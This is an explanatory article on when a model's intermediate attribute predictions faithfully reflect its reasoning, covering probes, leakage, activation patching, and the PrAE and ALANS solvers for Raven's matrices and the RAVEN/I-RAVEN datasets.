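# Reading a model's intermediate attribute predictions to trace its reasoning, and when the reading can be trusted

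## What intermediate predictions are and how they can mislead

An intermediate prediction is a value that a machine-learning model computes between receiving its input and giving its answer. The value usually describes an attribute, a property that a person can name, such as the size of a shape, the colour of a bird's wing, or the presence of a pedestrian on the road. Some papers call attributes "concepts". Researchers read these values to trace how a model arrived at its answer. Many neural networks have no such values to read, because their designers train them end to end, from pixels or text to the answer, without specifying what the network computes in between.

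Suppose a card shows a red square of size 4 and a blue circle of size 3, and the question is whether the square is larger. An end-to-end model prints only "yes". A model with intermediate predictions first prints a table (square, red, 4; circle, blue, 3) and then "yes". Although the table looks like the steps behind the answer, whether the model used it to reach the answer depends on where the table sits in the model.

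In a bottleneck model, the answer depends on the input only through the attribute values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes such a model as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into attribute values and f turns those values into the answer ŷ. For the card, f receives the table and the question but not the picture.

An attached readout is an extra output, or a decoder added later, that converts the network's internal numbers into the table. The network computes its answer by whatever route training has produced, and deleting the readout from the finished model doesn't change that answer. In a hybrid, the answer stage receives both the table and the picture. Koh and colleagues point out that editing a hybrid's table can affect the answer, but the picture remains a side channel, so nobody can test one attribute in isolation.

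Rendering turns predicted values into a picture or sentence that a person can check, for instance by redrawing the card from the table. A person can immediately see if a redrawn square is too big, but rendering also discards detail.

Where a model prints no table, researchers can try to decode one by computing each attribute's value from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a network holds at each layer for each position in the input (each word, say). In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. There is reason to expect hidden states to contain such values. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), collects evidence that language models work out unstated intermediate facts in their hidden states before they answer, but also that they often skip this step and reach the answer by a direct association.

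### Four ways the printed attributes can mislead

If the model prints its table and correctly answers "yes", most readers will believe the table. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that these readers confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. A text generator that has learned from human explanations can supply convincing reasons for a classifier's decisions whether or not the classifier used them. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that had no part in producing it. They also argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim has to be tested.

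An attribute prediction is faithful if its value represents the property its label names and the model uses that value to produce the answer. Either condition can fail even when the model correctly predicts "yes" for an attribute.

**A value is wrong.** The model prints size 5 for the square, which is incorrect, but its answer is still right because 5, like the true size, exceeds 3. Comparing the model's values with annotations, the values that people have recorded for the same cards, exposes the error. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They tested networks built from named steps against human annotations for 536 image examples and 215 text examples. In one case, the step that should find every dog in a picture misses one, but the network still correctly rejects the statement that all the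 dogs are black.

A predicted value can be wrong and still be faithful to the model's reasoning. If the model wrongly measures 5, prints 5 and compares 5 with 3, the table accurately records its reasoning but misdescribes the card. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human labels at all, because agreement with people measures plausibility. That seems too strict when the question is what a label means, because it is hard to see how else one could establish that "size" means size. But even a perfect score against annotations doesn't show that the model uses the values.

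**A label has changed meaning.** A model may label every square "circle" and every circle "square". Its answer stage, which was trained alongside these labels, looks up the "circle" entry whenever a question mentions a square, so the answers are still correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such a mapping a reasoning shortcut and warn that accuracy on the training data cannot reveal it, and that accuracy on test data may not either. Shape annotations would expose the swap, but these models are typically trained without any. The remaining option is to test the labels in new combinations. For example, a hand-written rule that counts squares from the shape column would return 1 instead of 2 when the model is shown two squares and a circle.

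**A score carries extra information.** The word "square" usually comes from rounding a score. Suppose the score is 0.90 on white cards and 0.93 on grey ones, and that in the training data the square is more often the larger shape on grey cards. Both scores round to "square", but the answer stage receives the raw score, so it can infer the background and use it to guess which shape is larger. This is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes it to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information.

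*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines scores for detecting leakage, based on information theory. One of them, as *Measuring What Matters* (2026) explains it, measures how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than its true value does. Every card in the example contains a square, so knowing that a square is present doesn't help predict the answer. If a prediction of 0.93 for "square present" makes "yes" more likely than a prediction of 0.90 does, the prediction is leaking information about the answer.

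**The value is not used.** Every entry in the table can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. One can test this by overwriting the square's size with 2, leaving the circle's at 3, and letting the model finish. If the model uses the entry, the answer should change to "no". If it stays at "yes", the model did not take its answer from that entry. In a bottleneck, this intervention only requires changing one number. In an attached readout, no later computation depends on the table, so editing it has no effect however the model reasoned, and the intervention has to change the hidden states instead.

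None of the four tests can replace the others. For example, a leaking model can still match every annotation, and the model with swapped names still responds correctly to a change of size.

### What a successful probe shows

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from hidden states. To probe for size, one runs the trained model on several thousand cards, saves the hidden state at some layer each time, and pairs it with the true size. One then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest, without changing the model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in hidden states.

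Even "contain" needs care, because the probe may have done the work. If a hidden state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task on top of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on those. The language model cannot have encoded tags that the experimenters drew at random, so accuracy on them reflects the probe's own ability to memorise words. They then defined

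selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe with one hidden layer, trained on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries of the vector, scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26.0. The linear probe's result is much better evidence about ELMo, though its accuracy on the real tags is almost the same. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer's lead comes from probes recognising individual words there. The equivalent test for the cards would be to give each card design a random "size" and see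 how well the probe learns it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language, because real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) while each word's random tag is fixed, so the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which by that measure made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Another way to block memorisation is to let no word appear in both the training and the test set of a probe, as Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) do in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*.

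If the probe passes all these checks, the attribute is present in the hidden state, but the model may still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, and did about equally well on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Without them, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, still above chance. A network trained only to compare sizes may likewise keep "red" in its hidden state because nothing in training removed it.

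The gap can exist even for an attribute that the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier research had found a direction in the hidden state that influences the model's output. They looked for that direction in three ways. To test a candidate, they took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's component along the candidate direction with the second person's and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should change to match the second person's.

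| How they found the direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Training on the swaps themselves | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Doing nothing at all also gives an error of 13.7. The direction that decoded best was useless for changing the answer.

The formula for the probe's weights explains this. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the weight is w = c / (s² + λ/n), where c is the covariance with the attribute, s² the variance along that direction, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction along which the hidden states barely vary can receive a very large weight even if its correlation with the attribute is tiny. A penalty limits that weight. The decoding errors were measured on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit the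 probe, which can make a probe with 4,096 free weights and no penalty look more accurate than it is. But the pattern also appeared in a small transformer for which Emneby and colleagues enumerated every input sequence of up to eight symbols, which ruled out sampling noise.

Other models show a milder version of this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into separate features while it answered true-or-false questions after being told to deceive. Removing 16 features that ranked high for a truth probe but not for the model's own output flipped 6 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high for both flipped 13 per cent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 per cent. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Probes could decode some task variables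 from the network, but removing those variables had about the same effect as a random removal.

### Activation patching

To establish use, then, one has to change the hidden state and watch the answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does it by deletion, stripping the attribute out of the hidden state. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Following the procedure in Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experiment on the cards would go like this:

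1. Prepare two cards that differ in one respect. Card A is the original. Card B is the same except that its square has size 2, so the right answer is "no".
2. Run the model on card A and save its hidden states.
3. Run the model on card B, but at one layer and position overwrite the hidden state with the one from card A.
4. See how far the answer moves from "no" towards "yes", and repeat for other layers and positions.

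Datta and colleagues express the movement as a fraction, (patched − B) / (A − B), where each term is the margin by which the model favours card A's answer in that run. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores "yes", 0 that it has no effect, and a negative value that it moves the margin the other way. They applied this to letter counting ("the number of a's in apple is"), where models of 2 to 9 billion parameters answered at close to chance. Probes still found the correct count in the hidden states, which shows that a correct intermediate attribute can precede a wrong answer. Using patching and other tools, they traced the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the correct answer's score.

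Copying a hidden state from A into B tests whether it is sufficient to bring back "yes", while copying from B into A tests whether it is necessary for keeping "yes". The results can differ. If a network stores the square's size in two places and either is enough, corrupting one copy changes nothing, and a careless experimenter will conclude that the model ignores size. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence of such backups, from work in which other components made up for about 70 per cent of the effect of a disrupted one. An answer that stays at "yes" after a single edit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use the edited information.

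Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs. Cards A and B have the same colours, so the experiment cannot show whether colour matters. A successful patch may carry more than intended. In a late layer, the hidden state from card A may already encode the verdict "yes" along with, or instead of, the size 4. The experimenter can check which was transferred by patching that hidden state into the model's run on a third card, whose square has size 2 and whose circle has size 6. If the patch transfers the size, the model compares 4 with 6 and the answer stays "no". If it transfers the verdict, the answer changes to "yes".

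## A solver of Raven's matrices whose predicted attributes can be drawn

The intermediate values in a bottleneck already have names, whereas an experimenter using activation patching has to work out what a hidden state contains before learning anything from moving it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, built such a bottleneck for Raven's matrices, a kind of visual puzzle common in intelligence tests. Their solver, the PrAE learner, predicts attributes of the objects in each picture, such as their size and colour. It then infers the rules that connect these attributes (the "abduction") and applies them to predict a missing picture. A drawing program can turn that prediction into an image.

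### The puzzles

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test John Raven created in the 1930s, a person sees a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing and chooses the panel that completes it from eight candidates. Suppose the panels in the top row contain 1, 2 and 3 triangles, those in the middle row 2, 3 and 5, and the first two in the bottom row 2 and 2. In both complete rows, the third panel has as many triangles as the first two combined, so the missing panel should contain 4. Counting up by one would also explain the top row, but not the middle row.

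RAVEN is a dataset of 70,000 such puzzles, which a program generates from a grammar of shapes and layouts. *Few-shot Concept Induction through Lenses of Intelligence Quotient Tests* (Zhang, 2022) describes its seven layouts, each with 10,000 puzzles. In the simplest, Center, every panel contains one object. A panel has up to four objects in 2x2Grid and up to nine in 3x3Grid. The other layouts combine two independent groups of objects, side by side (Left-Right), one above the other (Up-Down), or one inside the other (Out-InCenter and Out-InGrid).

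The objects are plain grey shapes with sharp outlines that never overlap, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Rules can govern five attributes: the number of objects, their position, their type (triangle, square and so on), their size and their colour, which is a shade of grey. Other properties vary at random as a distraction. Each rule applies along the rows, and there are four of them:

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example for size, in two rows |
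|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | 4, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 2 |
| Progression | The value changes by a fixed step | 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the first plus or minus the second | 1, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3 |
| Distribute three | Every row has the same three values in a different order | 1, 3, 6 and 6, 1, 3 |

When the arithmetic rule applies to position, it combines the sets of occupied cells instead of adding numbers. On average, about six rules operate at once in each puzzle. People without special training choose the right candidate 84.41 per cent of the time, ranging from 95.45 per cent on Center down to 79.55 per cent on 3x3Grid. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

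RAVEN's candidate answers have a flaw that lets a solver find the right one without looking at the puzzle. *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) explains that RAVEN's generator makes each wrong candidate by changing a single attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black square, then most of the eight candidates are large, most are black and most are square, so a solver can pick the panel with the most common values.

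I-RAVEN, a later version, has the same rules and layouts but generates its candidates in a hierarchy. For instance, it might change the colour of the right answer to get two panels, then the size of both to get four, then the shape of all four to get eight. Each value occurs in four candidates, so counting values no longer helps identify the right answer. Researchers usually report results on both datasets, and the pairs of results below give RAVEN first and I-RAVEN second.

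### From pixels to a predicted panel

The only part of PrAE that learns is a small image network. Everything after it is a fixed calculation with probabilities (summarised in Zhang, 2021). A window slides across each of the sixteen panels (eight in the puzzle and eight candidate answers), and the network receives one region at a time. For each region, it outputs the probability that the region contains an object and, assuming it does, separate probability distributions over the object's type, size and colour.

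The next stage turns these into distributions for whole panels. The probability that a panel contains k objects is

P(Number = k) = Σ P(b₁ = B₁) × P(b₂ = B₂) × … × P(b_N = B_N),

where B is a string of N zeros and ones that marks which of the N regions contain an object, and the sum runs over all strings with exactly k ones. Suppose a panel has two regions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 of containing an object. The probability of exactly one object is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and that of two is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. PrAE assumes that no panel is empty, so it drops the remaining 0.08 and rescales the others to 0.80 and 0.20. Similar sums give the panel's position, type, size and colour.

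To find the rule for an attribute, PrAE asks how well each rule fits these distributions:

P(rule | panels) ∝ Σ P(s₁ = S₁) × P(s₂ = S₂) × … × P(s₈ = S₈).

Here S assigns one value to each of the eight visible panels, and the sum runs over every assignment that satisfies the rule. For example, the true counts in the middle row of the triangle puzzle are 2, 3 and 5. Suppose the network gives each true count a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring count 0.1. For "plus", the assignment (2, 3, 5) contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the others that satisfy the rule, such as (2, 2, 4) and (3, 3, 6), bring the total to 0.56. A progression in steps of one gets only 0.072, mostly from (2, 3, 4), and "constant" gets 0. The full calculation covers all three rows at once. This also makes "distribute three" unlikely, because the top and middle rows have different sets of values.

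PrAE then executes the most probable rule on the bottom row. For a rule that combines two panels,

P(s₃ = S₃) ∝ Σ P(s₁ = S₁) × P(s₂ = S₂),

where the sum runs over the pairs that the rule maps to S₃. Suppose the network gives the first panel probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for one, two and three triangles, and the second panel 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. "Plus" can reach four triangles in three ways:

- 1 + 3, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
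- 2 + 2, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- 3 + 1, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

So P(4) = 0.59. The other possibilities are two triangles (0.02), three (0.23), five (0.15) and six (0.01).

This is a prediction of the missing panel, which PrAE makes before it considers any candidate. To choose one, it compares the predicted distributions with those that the image network produced for each candidate. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

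JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The divergence equals 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they don't overlap. A candidate that certainly has four triangles has a divergence of 0.24 from the prediction above, compared with 0.57 for one with three triangles and 0.68 for one with five. PrAE adds up the divergences for all the attributes and chooses the candidate with the smallest total.

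A reader can work out the effect of an intervention on this calculation by hand. Replacing the second panel's distribution with a count of three at probability 1 changes the prediction to 0.1 for four triangles, 0.8 for five and 0.1 for six. As in any bottleneck model, the answer is computed only from the predicted attributes. At test time PrAE executes only the rule it rated most probable, so the rule it reports is the one it used.

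### What the network learns from

Zhang and colleagues train PrAE's image network without labels for the type, size or colour of any object, which is why they describe PrAE as learning without visual attribute annotations. But they wrote the rules themselves, as logical constraints such as "the third number equals the first plus the second". They also trained PrAE with labels identifying the rule that governs each attribute in each puzzle, and extracting those labels from the dataset is the first step in the instructions for their code.

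The training signal from answers alone was too weak. Early in training the network's outputs are close to meaningless, so the inferred rules are too, and Zhang reports that PrAE had difficulty converging. The rule labels fix this by adding a penalty whenever PrAE infers the wrong rule. (The team at first also trained the network in stages, beginning with whether a region contains an object, but later found the stages unnecessary.)

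Rule labels also help match each output to the right attribute. Suppose size is labelled as a progression and colour as constant in one puzzle, and the reverse in another. Over thousands of such puzzles, only an output that tracks size can satisfy the size labels. But the labels leave the exact values less certain. If size is constant across a row, predicting 4, 4, 4 or 5, 5, 5 satisfies the label equally well. If the model still predicted the wrong value after training, that would be a reasoning shortcut.

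### Drawing the missing panel

Drawing the prediction can expose this kind of mistake. PrAE samples a value from each distribution it predicted for the missing panel and passes the values to a rendering engine, which draws the objects. Zhang shows two puzzles completed this way, one from Center and one from 2x2Grid.

Choosing the right candidate is a weaker check than drawing the answer, because the same network processes the candidates. Suppose the missing object has size 4, and the network assigns size 5 to everything that has size 4. PrAE may predict size 5 for the missing object. The network also assigns size 5 to the object in the right candidate, so the two match and PrAE answers correctly. The rendering engine doesn't share the network's error. It draws an object that is actually size 5, and a person who compares the drawing with the right candidate will notice that the object is too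 big.

Each drawing is only one sample, though. With the triangle distribution above, PrAE would draw four triangles 59 per cent of the time, three 23 per cent and five 15 per cent. A drawing with three triangles would look like an error even though the most probable count was right. Drawing the most probable values and printing their probabilities next to them would be more informative. The engine also has to make up whatever the solver didn't predict, such as how far each shape is rotated, so a drawing can differ from the right candidate without being wrong. Two drawings also cannot show how often the predictions are right.

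### Checking sizes, rules and answers separately

RAVEN's generator records the true attributes and rules of every puzzle, so one can measure accuracy at each stage. Zhang trained PrAE only on 2x2Grid and tested it on all seven layouts. Averaged over the layouts, it chose the right answer 65.03 / 77.02 per cent of the time, more often than any of nine end-to-end networks but less often than people. The results for size show what happened on the way to the answer:

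| Layout | Sizes correct | Rule for size correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 68.45 / 69.11 | 98.95 / 99.00 | 76.50 / 90.45 |
| 2x2Grid | 71.26 / 73.20 | 90.45 / 89.90 | 78.60 / 85.35 |
| Out-InCenter | 53.54 / 62.63 | 93.08 / 96.13 | 48.05 / 63.45 |
| 3x3Grid | 71.42 / 62.02 | 65.30 / 70.45 | 28.55 / 45.60 |

On Center, PrAE gets almost a third of the sizes wrong, yet nearly always infers the right rule for size. If the errors fell on panels at random, all eight visible sizes would be correct in about 5 per cent of RAVEN puzzles (0.6845 to the eighth power). So PrAE must often infer the right rule from sizes that are partly wrong.

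Part of the reason may be that "correct" refers only to the most probable size, while the rule depends on the whole distribution. Suppose every object in a row has size 4, and the network gives size 4 a probability of 0.45 and size 5 a probability of 0.55 each time. All three predictions count as errors, but "constant" still fits the row well, with a score of 0.45³ + 0.55³ = 0.26, and a progression is impossible because it would need a third size.

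The errors may also be systematic. Suppose the network predicted every size one step too large. A constant row of 4, 4, 4 would become 5, 5, 5, and a progression of 1, 2, 3 would become 2, 3, 4, so both rules would still hold. "Distribute three" would also hold, but arithmetic would not, because 1 + 4 = 5 would become 2 + 5 = 6.

This second explanation is an inference from how the rules work, and the published accuracies limit how far it can apply. If every size were shifted, none would be correct, so a shift can affect only some of the puzzles or some of the sizes. Suppose it affects whole puzzles, about 32 per cent of them on Center, and that arithmetic governs size in a quarter of those. If a shift always hid the arithmetic, PrAE would infer the wrong rule for size in about 8 per cent of puzzles, but it did so in about 1 per cent.

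A shift could still be there, because PrAE compares the rules with each other, and the right rule can have the highest score even if that score is low. Suppose that, for the earlier row 1, 4, 5, the network gives each true size a probability of 0.2 and the next larger size 0.8. "Plus" then scores 0.26, because mixed assignments such as 1 + 5 = 6 satisfy it, while a progression in steps of two scores 0.13. PrAE would correctly infer "plus" but execute it on the wrong sizes. If the bottom row had sizes 1 and 2, its most probable prediction would be 2 + 3 = 5. The network would most likely read the right candidate, with size 3, as a 4 and a wrong candidate, with size 4, as a 5, so PrAE would choose the wrong one.

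So a systematic shift would mostly cause wrong answers in puzzles where arithmetic governs size, even when the inferred rule is right. Accuracy averaged over all the rules can't show this pattern. Either a table of predicted sizes against true sizes or the answer accuracy for each rule would show whether it occurs.

PrAE makes many errors after it has found the rules. In RAVEN's Center configuration, the rules cover only type, size and colour, and PrAE inferred them correctly in 100, 98.95 and 97.60 per cent of puzzles, respectively. Even if the size and colour errors never occurred in the same puzzle, PrAE had all three rules right in at least 96.55 per cent of puzzles. It answered only 76.50 per cent correctly, so in at least 20 per cent of puzzles it had every rule right and still chose the wrong panel.

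I-RAVEN shows no such gap. The rules for type and colour were right 95.00 and 93.75 per cent of the time, less often than on RAVEN, but the answers were right more often, at 90.45 per cent. The probable reason is the difference in the wrong candidates. On RAVEN every wrong candidate differs from the right one in a single attribute, so one bad size prediction can make a wrong candidate look better than the right one. In the I-RAVEN example above, only three of the seven wrong candidates differ in a single attribute. The other four differ in two or three, so the remaining attributes can make up for an error in size.

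### Why nine objects are harder than one

On RAVEN's 3x3Grid, however, PrAE predicts the sizes of individual objects slightly better than on Center, but it gets the rule for size right only 65.30 per cent of the time. Unfamiliar objects are not an obvious cause either, because its accuracy on individual sizes is almost the same as on 2x2Grid, the layout it trained on.

Zhang attributes the failure to uncertainty that accumulates as the number of objects grows. A panel has a single size only if all its objects share it, so PrAE multiplies the probabilities for the individual objects. If the network gives the right size a probability of 0.9 for each of nine objects, the product is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Most of the panel's probability then goes to combinations in which at least one object has the wrong size, and little is left to tell the rules apart.

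PrAE's results for other attributes mostly support this. On RAVEN's 3x3Grid, the network correctly predicts whether a region contains an object 99.71 per cent of the time. Raised to the ninth power, that is still 97 per cent, and PrAE identifies the rule for number or position correctly in 92.80 per cent of puzzles. The network predicts a single object's colour correctly 62.69 per cent of the time, which falls to about 1.5 per cent when raised to the ninth power, and PrAE identifies the colour rule correctly in only 37.45 per cent of puzzles. These comparisons are rough because the probabilities a network assigns can differ from its accuracy and many panels have fewer than nine objects.

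The accumulation of errors explains the results for type less well. The network predicts type correctly for 83.49 per cent of objects and size for only 71.42 per cent, yet it gets the rule for type right slightly less often than the rule for size (63.95 against 65.30 per cent). If accumulation were the only cause, the order would be reversed. Perhaps errors in size tend to be consistent within a panel, while errors in type do not. If the network predicts all nine objects one step too large, their predicted sizes still match, so a consistent error does far less damage to a crowded panel than scattered errors do.

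The computation grows quickly with the number of cells, because PrAE considers every combination of values and a position value is a set of occupied cells. Four cells have 15 possible nonempty sets and nine have 511, so for a rule that combines two panels, the number of pairs rises from 225 to 261,121. Zhang gives this amount of computation as the reason for not training PrAE on 3x3Grid. According to the notes to the code by Zhang and colleagues, even testing on that layout can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

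A single accuracy would have misled someone trying to trace the network's reasoning. The answer accuracy on 3x3Grid might wrongly suggest that the network cannot recognise small objects, and the size accuracy on Center might wrongly suggest that it cannot find the rule.

### ALANS, which works out the operation itself

PrAE can only find rules that somebody has written down for it. Its successor ALANS (for "algebra-aware neuro-semi-symbolic" learner) keeps the image network and the attribute distributions but works out each operation from the puzzle. Zhang and colleagues do this by representing attribute values as matrices. A learned matrix M₀ stands for the value zero, and multiplying by another learned matrix M moves one step up, so the value k becomes MᵏM₀. A rule that combines two panels is a further matrix T, and ALANS chooses the T that minimises

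Σ ‖M(first) T M(second) − M(third)‖² + λ‖T‖²

over the first two rows, where M(first) is the matrix for the first panel's value, and so on. The last term keeps T from growing too large. When the values are uncertain, ALANS takes the expected error over their distributions. The problem has an exact solution, so ALANS can compute a new T for every puzzle.

We can illustrate the idea with ordinary numbers instead of matrices by representing the value k as 2ᵏ and ignoring the last term. In the triangle puzzle, the top row (1, 2, 3) requires 2 × T × 4 = 8, and the middle row (2, 3, 5) requires 4 × T × 8 = 32, so T = 1 in both. The bottom row then gives 4 × 1 × 4 = 16, which is 2⁴, so the missing panel has four triangles. ALANS has found the addition pattern without a built-in rule for addition.

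PrAE's output names the rule for the number attribute, such as "plus". ALANS's output gives only an operation on two panels and an unnamed matrix, so one has to apply the matrix to some values to see what it does. ALANS still trains with labels for the kind of rule, which can be unary (constant or progression), binary (arithmetic) or ternary (distribute three).

The freedom to choose T also weakens the link between values and their names. Suppose the network counted one triangle too many in every panel. PrAE's "plus" would lead to the wrong answer, as in the example with sizes. ALANS would count 2, 3, 4 in the top row and 3, 4, 6 in the middle row. The equations 4 × T × 8 = 16 and 8 × T × 16 = 64 both give T = ½. For the bottom row it would predict 8 × ½ × 8 = 32, or 2⁵. It would also count the right candidate's four triangles as five, so it would choose correctly even though every count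 was wrong. This follows from the algebra, and nothing suggests that it happened with ALANS's sizes, which were nearly all correct. Even so, right answers from ALANS are weaker evidence for its attribute values than right answers from PrAE.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALANS on 3x3Grid puzzles with rules it hadn't seen in training. In one test, they trained it on some rules of each kind and tested it on the others. In another, they trained it on unary rules and tested it on binary ones, and in a third they did the reverse. ALANS chose the right answer 79.63 / 65.42 per cent of the time on average across the three tests. The average fell to 48.65 / 45.20 per cent when they replaced the learned matrices with a separate encoding for each value, which no longer represented 4 as one step above 3.

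A version of ALANS given the true attribute values instead of the predicted ones reached 93.12 / 87.45 per cent. With RAVEN's candidates, this removes about two thirds of ALANS's errors, and the rest must come from the reasoning. Few designs allow errors to be separated this cleanly, because an end-to-end network has no place to insert the true values.

ALANS's errors at each stage also look different from PrAE's. With RAVEN's candidates, ALANS predicted 97.08 per cent of sizes correctly but identified the kind of rule for size in only 69.77 per cent of puzzles. PrAE, on Center, had inferred the right rule from much less accurate size predictions, though the layouts and tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALANS's result to its use of expected values. Even when the most probable size is right, any probability the image network gives to other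 sizes adds noise when ALANS fits T, so they think the network has to be certain as well as correct.

The results for colour show most clearly why it is risky to read ALANS's reasoning from its reported rules. In the test with unseen rules of each kind, again with RAVEN's candidates, ALANS chose the right answer in 78.45 per cent of puzzles but identified the kind of rule for colour in only 40.40 per cent. So in at least 38 per cent of puzzles, it chose the right answer despite misidentifying the kind of rule for colour. Someone who trusted its answers and accepted its rule for colour would often be wrong about the puzzle.

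That rule is also only part of what ALANS used. PrAE executes one rule at test time, but ALANS adds up the results of all the kinds of rule, each weighted by how well it fits. If "unary" has a weight of 0.4 and "binary" and "ternary" have 0.3 each, the reported rule is "unary", although the other two together contributed more to the answer. Zhang and colleagues draw the missing panel from the most probable operation and then the most probable value, but ALANS chooses among the candidates using the weighted sum, so the panel it draws could differ from the one it chooses.

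## End-to-end networks and language models on the same matrices

PrAE outputs sizes and rules before it answers, so researchers can locate its errors. An end-to-end solver takes in the eight panels and eight candidates and outputs a score for each candidate, so researchers can study only its answers.

For comparison with PrAE, Zhang trained nine end-to-end networks on 2x2Grid alone and tested them on all seven layouts. The table shows the percentage correct for five of them, first on RAVEN and then on I-RAVEN, where guessing would get 12.5% on either.

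| Network | All layouts | 2x2Grid | Left-Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 52.96 / 22.84 | 61.55 / 31.10 | 68.10 / 20.60 |
| ResNet+DRT | 31.56 / 13.26 | 39.55 / 14.30 | 25.65 / 12.15 |
| SRAN | 15.56 / 29.06 | 38.80 / 38.30 | 9.45 / 29.55 |
| LEN | 12.29 / 13.60 | 41.40 / 18.20 | 3.95 / 12.55 |
| WReN | 9.86 / 14.87 | 29.60 / 20.50 | 4.40 / 13.75 |

PrAE averaged 65.03% on RAVEN and 77.02% on I-RAVEN. Zhang interprets the networks' weak scores as a sign that the networks overfit to their training data. But CoPINet does half as well on I-RAVEN's 2x2Grid as on RAVEN's. Unfamiliar layouts can't explain this gap, since CoPINet trained on 2x2Grid. The two datasets have the same rules and differ only in their wrong answer choices.

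### How the candidates give the answer away

RAVEN's right answer is the candidate with the most common attribute values, a giveaway that I-RAVEN removes. A network that works from pixels doesn't have to count values. It only has to find the candidate that most resembles the others, and CoPINet's design makes this easy. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, built it around a subtraction:

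Contrast(F(a)) = F(a) − h(Σ F(a′)).

F(a) is the network's description of the puzzle completed with candidate a. The sum runs over all eight candidates, and h is a learned summary of what they have in common.

Zhang and colleagues trained CoPINet on all seven layouts, and it answered 91.42 per cent of RAVEN problems correctly, compared with 84.41 per cent for people. In a version with a simpler training loss, removing the subtraction cut accuracy from 86.16 to 20.75 per cent. They concluded that contrasting is crucial to reasoning in machines, as it is in people. But the subtraction also gives the network information about what the candidates share, which is enough to find the answer on RAVEN.

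RAVEN accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, because the same generator made the training and test puzzles and the shortcut works on both. CoPINet's poor results on I-RAVEN support the shortcut explanation. Its 99.10 per cent accuracy on RAVEN's Left-Right layout, where people score 86.36 per cent, also supports it, but more weakly. Left-Right has six attributes and Center has three, so if the generator spreads its seven changes evenly, each correct value appears in six or seven of the eight candidates in Left-Right, compared with five or six in Center.

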